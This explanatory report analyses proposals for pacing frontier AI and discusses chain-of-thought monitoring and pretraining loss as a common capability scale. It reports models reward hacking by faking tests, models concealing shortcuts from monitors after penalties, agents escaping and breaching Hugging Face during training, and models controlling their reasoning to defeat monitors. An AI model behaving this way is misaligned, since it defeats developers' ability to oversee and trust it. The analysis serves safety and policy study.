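After one year, the developer can achieve what would have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP with the original algorithms, and after two years, 9 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer has obeyed the law, but its effective compute has grown ninefold. To prevent that growth, regulators would have had to lower the cap to a ninth of its original level, about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and they would have needed to know how fast algorithms were improving to choose the right figure.

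The cap would still have slowed the developer down. If its physical compute would otherwise have grown fourfold a year (again an illustrative figure), its effective compute would have grown twelvefold a year, or 144-fold in two years. Under the cap, the same growth would take about four and a half years. The cap therefore more than halves the pace in this example, assuming it doesn't make algorithms improve faster. That assumption is generous, because the developer could use the chips it can't put into a bigger training run for experiments on better algorithms.

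Developers can also move compute from training a model to running it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason before answering, and it performs better on many tasks when it has more time to think. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed the same month. Developers can also run dozens or hundreds of small models in parallel, each below any cap.

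The bill used compute to decide which models it covered, not to forbid larger ones, but a cap on compute would have the same measurement problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute used to produce artificial training data, and whether a run that fails and restarts from a checkpoint counts twice. If a model keeps learning after release, all the compute that customers use might count as training compute. These choices can change the total a great deal. For Olmo, counting the artificial data would increase the chip time by more than half.

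A cap at 10^26 FLOP would also have permitted most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A much lower cap would constrain the leading companies more, but it would apply to many more developers each year as chips got cheaper.

### Capping the compute spent on research

One way to limit substitution is to cap experiments as well as the final training run. The most detailed plan for this is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. Under the plan, each company would record what all its chips are doing, classify the work, and, after an independent audit, publish the share of computing power used for each type of work. The company would then limit the share used to make AI more capable and devote the rest to customers and safety research.

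In their example, a company starts out using 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration driven by AI that improves AI, by about a year. They don't think this would be enough to keep AI under human control, and want governments to use the year to set up a more durable system.

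The classification deliberately counts any work that makes models more capable towards the cap, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experiments, producing and filtering data, training, and running models internally to support any of these. Serving customers is exempt unless the company feeds the results back into training. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no precise definition and that many cases are borderline, but they consider this tolerable as long as a company cannot use the exempt categories for work that greatly advances capabilities.

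Limiting all research compute has some theoretical support. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which a time horizon depends on compute and algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. Slower compute growth therefore slows progress through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. On METR's recent figures, time horizons would then double every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6. The model also implies that progress would eventually stop if compute stopped growing, whereas the earlier calculation had algorithms improving threefold a year regardless.

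The model produces this result partly because it excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers improve algorithms faster and faster without more compute. But that scenario is close to what advocates of pacing fear most. If AI agents became good enough at choosing experiments to need far fewer of them, a compute cap would become much less effective just when it was needed.

A cap on a company's share of compute has a more immediate weakness, because total compute grows. Lowering the share used for capabilities research from 64% to 15% cuts that research's compute by a factor of about 4.3. If total compute triples every year, research held at 15% will have its original amount of compute again in roughly 16 months. The company can stay within the cap as its research grows by building data centres for its customers, which it wants to do anyway.

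Alek Westover, who also writes for the AI Futures Project, suggests a version without this problem in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026). It would cap each company's spending on compute for AI research at either zero or 10% of its total compute spending at the end of 2026. Later growth would not raise the cap, but if regulators measured spending in dollars, companies could buy more compute under it as chips got cheaper. Companies would not need to agree on how capable their models are, but the rule would require a reliable record of how much compute each had at the end of 2026. Companies would have a reason to overstate that amount.

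In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof combines several limits. A hard cap on total research compute would guard against risks that could arise suddenly, such as misalignment. Below that cap, a progressive tax on research compute would slow broader social harms, which grow more gradually. A separate cap on each training run would make evasion harder. A company willing to pay the tax could go faster, so the tax alone would slow the richest developers least.

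In the Institute for Progress's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that the government specify in advance when automated AI research is likely to create severe risks. A company that crossed such a threshold would face incentives to shift resources away from the riskiest research and towards safer automation or wider use of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, and waiting for evidence commits a government to less than shifting resources from the start. However, someone has to choose the threshold and notice when a company has crossed it, while research may be accelerating.

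### Delaying a model's help with its successor

The wait in Amodei's plan limits AI labour instead of compute. Anthropic already applies a shorter wait to itself. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reported that for 14 days after training a new model, the company does not use it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Westover would go further and bar models from AI research for their first six months.

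METR's trend gives a rough idea of how much capability a developer would give up because of these waits. On that trend, a model that is 90 days older has a time horizon about 57% as long. The table gives the same calculation for each proposal, assuming that models improve smoothly.

| Wait before helping with AI research | Source of the proposal | Time horizon of the best permitted helper, relative to the newest model |
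|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic's present practice | 92% |
| 60 days | Amodei, lower figure | 68% |
| 90 days | Amodei, upper figure | 57% |
| 6 months | Westover | 31% |

Anthropic's own rule therefore hinders it very little. Even the longer waits would at first be a fixed handicap, because the permitted helpers would keep improving, just later. A delay also doesn't slow the human part of research, and people still lead most of the work at Anthropic.

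The effect would be much greater if AI came to do nearly all the work. If a model could build its successor in two weeks, there could be 26 generations in a year, but only three or four if each new model had to wait 90 days before starting. The same rule would hardly affect a developer whose models take many months to build. A delay is therefore well suited to addressing the danger of recursive self-improvement, where AI builds better AI with less and less human involvement, but poorly suited to slowing the progress that people and existing models make now. A cap on research compute would affect both.

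A developer under such a rule could run more copies of an older model or give it more time to think. It could describe the new model's research as safety work, which Amodei would exempt. It could also divide a large improvement into small updates, none of which made the model "much more capable" than the last. A regulator would have to compare each update with a fixed reference version, or the small steps could add up without triggering a wait. Olmo 3.1, which only continued an existing training run, shows how this might happen.

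Another option Westover offers is to bar all models made after January 2026 from AI research, which avoids the moving comparison. The permitted models would then fall further behind the newest ones every month. The difficulty would be deciding whether a company that fine-tuned a January model in June had made a new model.

Anthropic has also postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and may extend the delay. This directly slows one company's largest training run, but Amodei presents both the delay and the 14-day wait as experiments, not permanent commitments, and Anthropic can end them at any time.

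### Capping how capable a model may be

A ceiling on capability avoids most of the problems of substitution, because it applies to the result. A developer who replaces compute with better algorithms gains nothing if the resulting model is still over the limit. Amodei, Altman and Brockman propose conditional ceilings, which a company could pass once its safeguards were good enough. Others want a permanent ceiling. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded to Amodei's essay by calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to that effect.

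The effect of a capability ceiling depends on how capability is measured, and OpenAI favours pretraining loss. A developer could comply by improving abilities that the measure misses, or by releasing a model just under the limit and letting customers add better scaffolding. Training can also produce unexpected results, so a company might learn that it had crossed the ceiling only after building the model. A ceiling would therefore need tests during training, with enough margin for the company to stop before crossing it.

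A more serious objection is that lifting the ceiling could cause a sudden jump in capability. Suppose the ceiling holds finished models at their present level for two years but allows research to continue. At the illustrative threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency, developers could then reach the ceiling with a ninth of the compute. If regulators removed it at that point, a company using its original compute with the new algorithms would get nine times the effective compute in a single run. If the company had also kept buying chips at the fourfold annual rate assumed earlier, the increase would be 144-fold. Two years of progress would arrive in the months that one run takes, and nobody would have studied the models in between.

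Researchers call this an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, which considers restrictions on training compute, defines it as how much more capable leading laboratories could quickly make their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to. Accumulated algorithmic improvements also make a ceiling harder to enforce while it is in place. If building a model at the limit takes only a ninth as much compute after two years, many more companies and governments can afford to build one, and a secret project can exceed the limit with fewer chips.

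According to AI Impacts, an overhang leads to rapid progress later only if the restriction ends suddenly or somebody evades it, and only if developers can then catch up with where they would have been without it. Defenders of ceilings can therefore answer that regulators should raise them in small steps. The changing limits that Altman and Brockman describe would work this way, as long as no step was too large. For limits on compute, felipecalerof recommends caps that rise at an adjustable rate, partly because a full pause that ended too early might give people no extra time in the critical period, or even leave them with less.

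Catching up may also take longer than calculated, because developers need large runs to learn how a new method behaves at scale, and a ceiling prevents those runs. A cap on research compute would also reduce the stock of unused algorithms. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes a stricter proposal, the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", in which the United States and China would temporarily agree to pause frontier research itself for a couple of years. Even if developers caught up completely, they would only reach the point they would have reached without the ceiling. People would still have had two years to prepare, though the change they then faced would be more abrupt.

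### Making deployment depend on a safety case

A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. Under the version that Westover criticises, a company must present one before it deploys a model. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company must stop development until it has dealt with their concerns. The attraction of this rule is that how fast a company can proceed depends on how good its safeguards are, however much compute it uses.

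Westover thinks the rule would take effect too late and cover too little. A company that never deploys a dangerous model could still have such poor security that a foreign government steals its algorithms. Waiting to slow down until danger is close is also risky, because the measures for slowing down may work less well than expected. And competitors have little reason to trust a company that promises to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now has already made a sacrifice.

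He also argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let companies continue. Westover expects that dangerous models would often pass, giving their developers official approval. Without a clear standard, auditors might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. The rule could also discourage companies from running risky tests, such as those for hacking ability, which would leave the public with less information about what models can do.

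Amodei's plan partly addresses this. It requires assessments, which also cover a company's security, when training or internal use begins rather than at public release. But assessing earlier does not improve the underlying science. Westover proposes alternatives, such as a six-month wait or a fixed compute budget, that an auditor can check without deciding whether a model is safe. They are crude, since they slow a careful company as much as a reckless one. Westover accepts this for now and calls them a stopgap while researchers develop a better science of risk assessment.

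A developer under a safety-case rule can advance as fast as it likes, as long as auditors accept its arguments. If the rule applies only to deployment, the developer may also avoid scrutiny for some time by keeping its best model in-house. To prevent this, anyone drafting such a rule should state that internal use counts as deployment.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would shift the law's duties to large AI developers as organisations, whatever the size or design of any one model. Their sample text applies to any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on the research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They present the figure as an illustration and suggest that a law could count only spending on compute.

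They compare AI developers to banks, which regulators supervise because a bank's mistakes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it stays much the same after it leaves the factory, but AI developers change their models, methods and security all the time. Some dangers do not come from any single model. For example, a company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm, or combine a capable agent with a weaker model that has dangerous biological knowledge.

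Under this approach, a company cannot escape coverage by substituting reinforcement learning for pretraining, or a hundred small models for one large one, because all of it counts as spending on AI. The threshold would cover between five and ten American companies, based on Ball and Ramakrishnan's estimate of who was building frontier systems in 2025, and would exclude start-ups.

But a spending threshold does not by itself slow any company. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what covered companies would have to do, which could range from publishing reports to accepting one of the limits above. If the duties were light, a covered company could meet them all and still advance quickly. The threshold would also miss developers that reach high capability cheaply by following others. A company that distilled a frontier model for a few million dollars would stay far below $1 billion,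 even if its model had much the same dangerous abilities as the original.

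## A limit some developers already follow: not training on written reasoning

At least two leading developers, Google and OpenAI, already voluntarily avoid rewarding or penalising what a model writes in its chain of thought, and score its actions and final answers instead. This limit does little to slow AI development. It is meant to keep the written reasoning informative, so that people and monitoring software can use it to spot misbehaviour. Both companies have nevertheless trained on reasoning by accident, and so has Anthropic.

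### Why written reasoning can reveal misbehaviour

Nearly all leading models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a stack of layers. While a transformer works on one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To use a late result in an early layer, the model has to write it down and read it back. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that the model therefore has to use its chain of thought as working memory when a problem takes enough consecutive steps. Models learn in pretraining to use words much as people do, so people can usually follow this text. The position paper has 41 authors, including Pachocki and researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta.

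On easier tasks, a model often writes out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. Training can change this habit much more easily than it can remove the need for written reasoning as working memory on harder tasks, so monitoring is most dependable for misbehaviour that takes long planning.

Ordinary reinforcement learning puts little pressure on the reasoning to look good. If the score depends only on the final answer, including a plan to cheat in the reasoning does not itself lower the score. The chain of thought can therefore contain plans that the model would not mention in its answer.

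OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how useful it is to monitor a model's written reasoning, using 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. It defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated. The main score, g-mean², multiplies the share of cheating attempts that the monitor catches by the share of innocent attempts that it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. However, the chain-of-thought monitors did badly on one test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

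OpenAI now runs such monitors on all its frontier reinforcement learning. When it replayed the July attack with its new safeguards, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI designed the safeguards with that attack in mind, and they also examine tool use and patterns inside the model, so the replay does not show how much readable reasoning helped. In September, the monitoring system flagged a real escape within 15 minutes.

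### How a penalty can hide a behaviour without removing it

Since monitors can spot plans to cheat, developers could penalise the model for writing them. Suppose a model practises on programming problems and earns one point whenever its code passes the tests. Honest code passes 40% of the time, while a shortcut that tricks the tests (which researchers call reward hacking) always passes. The developers then subtract 0.8 points whenever a monitor finds the shortcut mentioned in the reasoning. These illustrative numbers give the following average scores.

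| Kind of attempt | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest code | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning mentions | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning does not mention | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Training without the penalty rewards shortcuts whether or not the model mentions them, but once the penalty is added, attempts that take the shortcut without mentioning it score highest. If even a few of the model's attempts happen to do this, reinforcement learning makes them more common, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The penalty would encourage honest code only if the model could not take the shortcut without writing about it, or if another check caught the unmentioned cases.

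Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported this effect in March 2025. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* reports that they used GPT-4o to read the chain of thought of a more advanced reasoning model during training. The reasoning often announced the shortcut, with phrases such as "Let's hack". In one case, the model wrote a function that just returned "true", because the tests checked only that the program finished successfully. In another, it replaced 19 project files with imitations that passed the tests without doing anything. Two kinds of shortcut spread to nearly all the practice environments before the researchers fixed the flaws. When the researchers instead penalised the model for its "bad thoughts", it soon stopped revealing its intentions but kept taking shortcuts.

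### The comparison behind Google's figures

Google disclosed a similar effect on 13 October 2026, when it released its model Gemini 4 Argon. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The run was small and did not contribute to any Google product.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), compares the start of the run with the end. Features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related terms in its reasoning became 61% less common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

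The 61% measures a fall in the use of certain words, not the share of shortcuts that became silent. The rise in the silent share better indicates how much a monitor would miss. If the number of shortcuts grew by 26%, as their outward signs did, the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled.

These changes alone do not show that the penalty was responsible. Reinforcement learning can alter a model's language for other reasons, and a model that has practised a shortcut many times may no longer need to write it out. Google therefore looked at a comparable run in which the scoring system could no longer see the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, though it comes from one small run and a similar one rather than repeated trials. It is not evidence that the penalty made shortcuts more common.

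Anyone judging whether a training method has damaged monitorability needs comparisons like these. If Google had tested only the final model, it would have found that about a third of the model's shortcuts went unmentioned, but not that this share had tripled during training or why. To learn that, Google needed records from the start of the run and from a run without the penalty, but it didn't need a common scale for comparing its model with other companies' models.

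### Accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three cases, all disclosed by Anthropic, in which models' written reasoning was exposed to scoring during training. With Claude Opus 4, the company had not decided whether to keep the chain of thought out of scoring. With Opus 4.6, a technical error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training attempts, mostly near the end of training. A separate error exposed it in about 8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

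Redwood Research thinks that someone who read 100 random examples of what the scoring system received would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of attempts are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones all look clean is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. But if only one attempt in 10,000 is faulty, the same check finds a fault about 1% of the time. Automated tests can cover far more attempts by changing only the reasoning and seeing whether the score changes.

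Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) acknowledged errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that the errors posed no significant safety risk for Mythos Preview but reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. OpenAI then built an automatic detector, searched its past training runs and found that it had made the mistake too. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, two "mini" models and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, according to SDP Noticias' *OpenAI detecta error en GPT-5 y descarta riesgos de seguridad inmediatos*. The scores that wrongly took reasoning into account rewarded useful work, penalised needless requests for confirmation, or penalised a model for obeying malicious instructions hidden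 in its input. None of them was meant to target the chain of thought. SDP Noticias reports that less than 0.6% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training samples were affected, while Redwood Research reports 1.5%.

OpenAI concluded that the models had probably not become harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed. Letting the graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores, and the affected models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during that part of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and got the same result, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. The reviewer wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident had added.

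The remaining concern is that training could suppress rare statements. Suppose that a model mentioned a wish for power in one of every thousand affected attempts, and that the scoring system marked it down only in those cases. At the 1.5% figure, that would be about 15 attempts per million. The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish while its general monitorability score stayed the same, and its developers would lose some of their best evidence that something was wrong. Redwood Research thought it unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the training had suppressed such signs. It could not rule this out, partly because OpenAI keeps the scale of its reinforcement learning secret, and even a very weak pressure might matter in a large enough run.

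### What the companies have committed to

Google writes in its safety report that "we avoid training directly against our monitors", a passage thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google also avoids using the monitors' findings as a training signal elsewhere, but it does use them to fix flaws in its practice environments. It urges other developers to keep their models' reasoning transparent. As worded, the commitment covers monitors, so it might not cover a different scoring system that happened to read the reasoning.

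OpenAI has a strict policy against directly grading the chain of thought during reasoning training, according to SDP Noticias. The policy covers only direct grading, so training could still affect the chain of thought indirectly. OpenAI can also still fine-tune a new model on an older model's outputs.

Anthropic's position is less firm. It reports the exposures as errors, but Redwood Research notes that readable reasoning was not a top priority for Anthropic, because the company's risk report relied little on such reasoning. Korbak and colleagues signed their paper as individuals, so the paper does not commit their employers.

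A law based on these practices would have to define "training on reasoning" carefully. A literal ban would prohibit the fine-tuning that taught Olmo 3 Think to reason, because its examples included written reasoning for the model to imitate. A narrower rule could forbid any reward or penalty that depends on the content of the chain of thought. Outside reviewers could then check compliance by reading the training code to see whether the scoring systems had access to that content, without measuring how capable the model was.

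### Pressures that the rule leaves in place

Even a developer that follows this rule perfectly can make its model's reasoning less informative. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so if training rewards answers that look good, the reasoning may start to look good too. Limits on reasoning length encourage the model to write less. If people who rate answers can also see the reasoning, their reactions to it may influence later training.

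Google's exception lets engineers repair a practice environment when a monitor finds a shortcut, by removing the flaw that made it possible. Training still rewards shortcuts that the model does not mention. Korbak and colleagues warn that, over many training runs, this could put a kind of evolutionary pressure on the chain of thought. Leaving the flaws in place would be worse, because training would then reward the shortcuts the monitor found as well.

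New models can also inherit the problem from older ones. OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of their predecessors, so a new model may learn to leave things out of its reasoning by imitating an older one, even if nobody scored the new model's own reasoning. This makes it hard to find an unaffected model to compare against.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that Claude models write down much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models, and that the accidents are not the main reason. Claude does not strongly separate its private reasoning from its answers and sometimes reasons in the answer itself, so training pressure on one probably affects the other. This is an informed guess. In its review of OpenAI's accident, Redwood Research argued that campaigners and company staff should not focus too much on preventing direct training on reasoning, because other pressures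 may matter more than accidentally scoring a tiny share of it.

### What the rule costs

Some training on reasoning could make models safer. A developer might reward valid steps of argument, or use the reasoning to supervise a task whose result is hard to check. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, "though far from clear", that such methods could substantially improve alignment. They therefore warn against unconditional commitments to preserve the chain of thought in its present form. If a method greatly improved a model's alignment and made it only slightly harder to monitor, a developer might reasonably use it.

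Siegel and Turpin, writing for Scale AI, describe fine-tuning that teaches a model to admit in its reasoning when a cue has influenced it. In their example, a prompt mentions that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A, and the scoring system rewards A even when it is wrong. An ordinary model invents reasons for choosing A, while a model fine-tuned this way acknowledges the cue. A ban on all training on reasoning would forbid this method, but a ban only on rewarding or penalizing reasoning would probably permit it, since it works by fine-tuning.

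Keeping a model easy to monitor can also take more computing power. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then gave them all the same kind of reinforcement learning. A larger model can do more of its thinking internally, without writing it down. OpenAI found that a developer could often replace a large model that reasons little with a smaller one that reasons more, losing only a little capability and making the model much easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more compute to produce its longer reasoning, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, so the exact size of the trade-off is uncertain. Competition gives developers an incentive to avoid using this extra compute, and a rule about scoring does not require them to use it.

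### Whether reasoning will stay readable anyway

In late 2025, the evidence was fairly reassuring. OpenAI tracked monitorability through two frontier reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose early and then changed little. In March 2026, the company began reporting how well its models could control their reasoning when instructed to, for example by answering a genetics question without writing the word "chromosome" in the chain of thought. A low score is desirable because a model with little control over its reasoning should be less able to disguise it. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time with long reasoning, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, and in the accompanying study reinforcement learning reduced this ability more than tenfold.

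Six months later, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, Financial Express reports in *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. These figures are for shorter reasoning than the March result, so they are directly comparable with each other but not with that result. Astra also sometimes wrote less reasoning when it was told about the monitoring. Monitorability declined despite OpenAI's policy against grading reasoning, so the policy is not enough to keep models monitorable.

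OpenAI did not find that Astra routinely deceives people, and following an instruction to reason differently is not the same as hiding misbehaviour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many serious misalignment warnings as Sol. But to the extent that those warnings depend on the written reasoning, the drop is less reassuring when that reasoning has become less reliable. Google's experience with Gemini 4 Argon is similar. According to thezvi, the model's reasoning is readable by default, and it can often defeat a monitor when it has a motive to, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

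A change in architecture could weaken monitoring much further. Researchers have built experimental models that reason at length in internal numbers instead of words. Such a model may not need to write down any of its reasoning, so a developer could follow a rule against scoring written reasoning and still leave monitors with nothing to read.

One response is to limit the loss of monitorability itself. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers test monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability falls during training, a developer could go back to an earlier checkpoint. Such a limit would cover losses from indirect pressure and new architectures as well as direct penalties, but it needs a reference version and an agreed test. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released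 most of OpenAI's test data and the code for its g-mean² score, which other developers could use. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a check that needs fewer resources, in which a general-purpose language model judges how legible the reasoning is and how much of the necessary thinking it includes.

Nobody has established how high a score would make monitoring safe to rely on, and tests can be developed too late. In October 2026, Cheng pointed out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any current model. Google released the model before the test existed, so nobody knew this at the time. Developers that keep old checkpoints can at least apply new tests to them later.

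## Measuring every developer's models on one scale

A reviewer doesn't need to know how capable a model is to check that scoring software never reads its reasoning. An industry-wide ceiling on capability is harder to enforce, because developers can stop at the same point only if someone can measure all their models on one scale. OpenAI wants to base that scale on pretraining loss. Anthropic accepts loss as an early warning but thinks a limit needs other measures too.

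### From loss per token to bits per byte

Pretraining loss depends on the probability *p* that a model gives to each correct token, such as "chocolate" after "I really like" in an example from Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). For a text of *N* tokens,

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*

perplexity = e^loss

The loss is measured in nats, which are like bits but use the natural logarithm instead of base 2. A loss of 0.80 nats gives a perplexity of about 2.2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

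The result depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models each give "chocolate" a 25% chance. One treats the word as a single token, so its loss on the word is 1.39. The other splits it into "choc" and "olate" and gives "olate" a 100% chance after "choc", so its losses are 1.39 and 0, which average 0.69. Both models give the word the same probability, yet the second appears twice as good. The online notes *Perplexity of a probability distribution* therefore rule out comparing perplexity between models with different token vocabularies.

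Bits per byte removes this distortion, because a file has the same number of bytes for every model:

bits per byte = (tokens × loss per token) / (bytes × ln 2)

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats into bits. In the following invented example, two models predict the same file of 1,000,000 bytes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 250,000 | 320,000 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 nats | 0.65 nats |
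| Total error | 200,000 nats | 208,000 nats |
| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.300 |

A is the better predictor because B's total error is 4% larger. B's error per token is almost 19% lower only because its total is spread over 70,000 more predictions. The total error also determines how far each model could compress the file, which is to about 36,100 bytes with A and 37,500 with B. This is why Pachocki describes pretraining as training a "compressor".

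### What OpenAI published and proposed

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its models from GPT-3.5 onwards. It measured them on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table combines OpenAI's account of what its models could do at each level with 机器之心's exact figures for the two newest models, from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The second column converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

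| Loss | Typical probability | Model | Abilities that OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Productive use of a chain of thought |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Recent models | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.761 | 47% | GPT-6.2 Astra | Major results on open mathematical problems, at about 0.76 |
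| 0.732 | 48% | Unreleased model, November 2026 | – |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | – | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and commit not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he set no first limit or date. A first limit of 0.70 would affect OpenAI almost immediately, because the unreleased model is 0.029 below Astra and another drop of that size would bring the company to 0.703.

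Developers can measure loss on strong and weak models alike, whereas most tests are useful for only a few years. GPT-2 and GPT-3 would fail most of today's tests, and GPT-4 scored close to the maximum on the tests that researchers used for those earlier models. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning starts, so a limit based on it could take effect before the stage at which OpenAI's agents first reached the internet. Loss can be used regardless of how much of the research AI did. Kaplan agrees that loss reflects capability far better than training compute does, because recent progress has come mainly from algorithms. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run.

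Loss ranks OpenAI's models much better than it predicts what they can do. Pachocki stresses that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which level, and he doesn't know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.70. A limit in that range would be a precaution against unknown abilities, so negotiators would have little evidence for choosing 0.70 over 0.72. The link between loss and mathematical ability is also less certain than it looks. As thezvi observes, OpenAI was improving everything at the same time, so a lower loss may not have caused the breakthrough that arrived with it.

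Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki admitting several other weaknesses. Developers use different test data and different mixtures of training data. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It does not capture gains from outside pretraining, especially those from chain-of-thought reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest loss any model could reach, because text is partly unpredictable.

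The last weakness matters more as models improve. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code were 0.50, a fall from 0.80 to 0.75 would remove a sixth of the avoidable error, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.55 would remove half. Evenly spaced limits would therefore each permit a larger real advance than the one before, when caution mattered most. Pachocki expects smaller falls in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence.

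OpenAI's own curve may also contain errors. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that its shape is an artefact of the measurement, though thezvi doubts this but cannot rule it out, because OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. OpenAI also changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki concedes code is a poor test of the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

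### Putting two companies on the same scale

Microsoft soon showed that companies can compare their models. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's file and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so their losses are directly comparable. In a statement that thezvi quotes, Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, called this access a special case. He expects comparisons with other companies to need new test data and perhaps a different measure, bits per byte.

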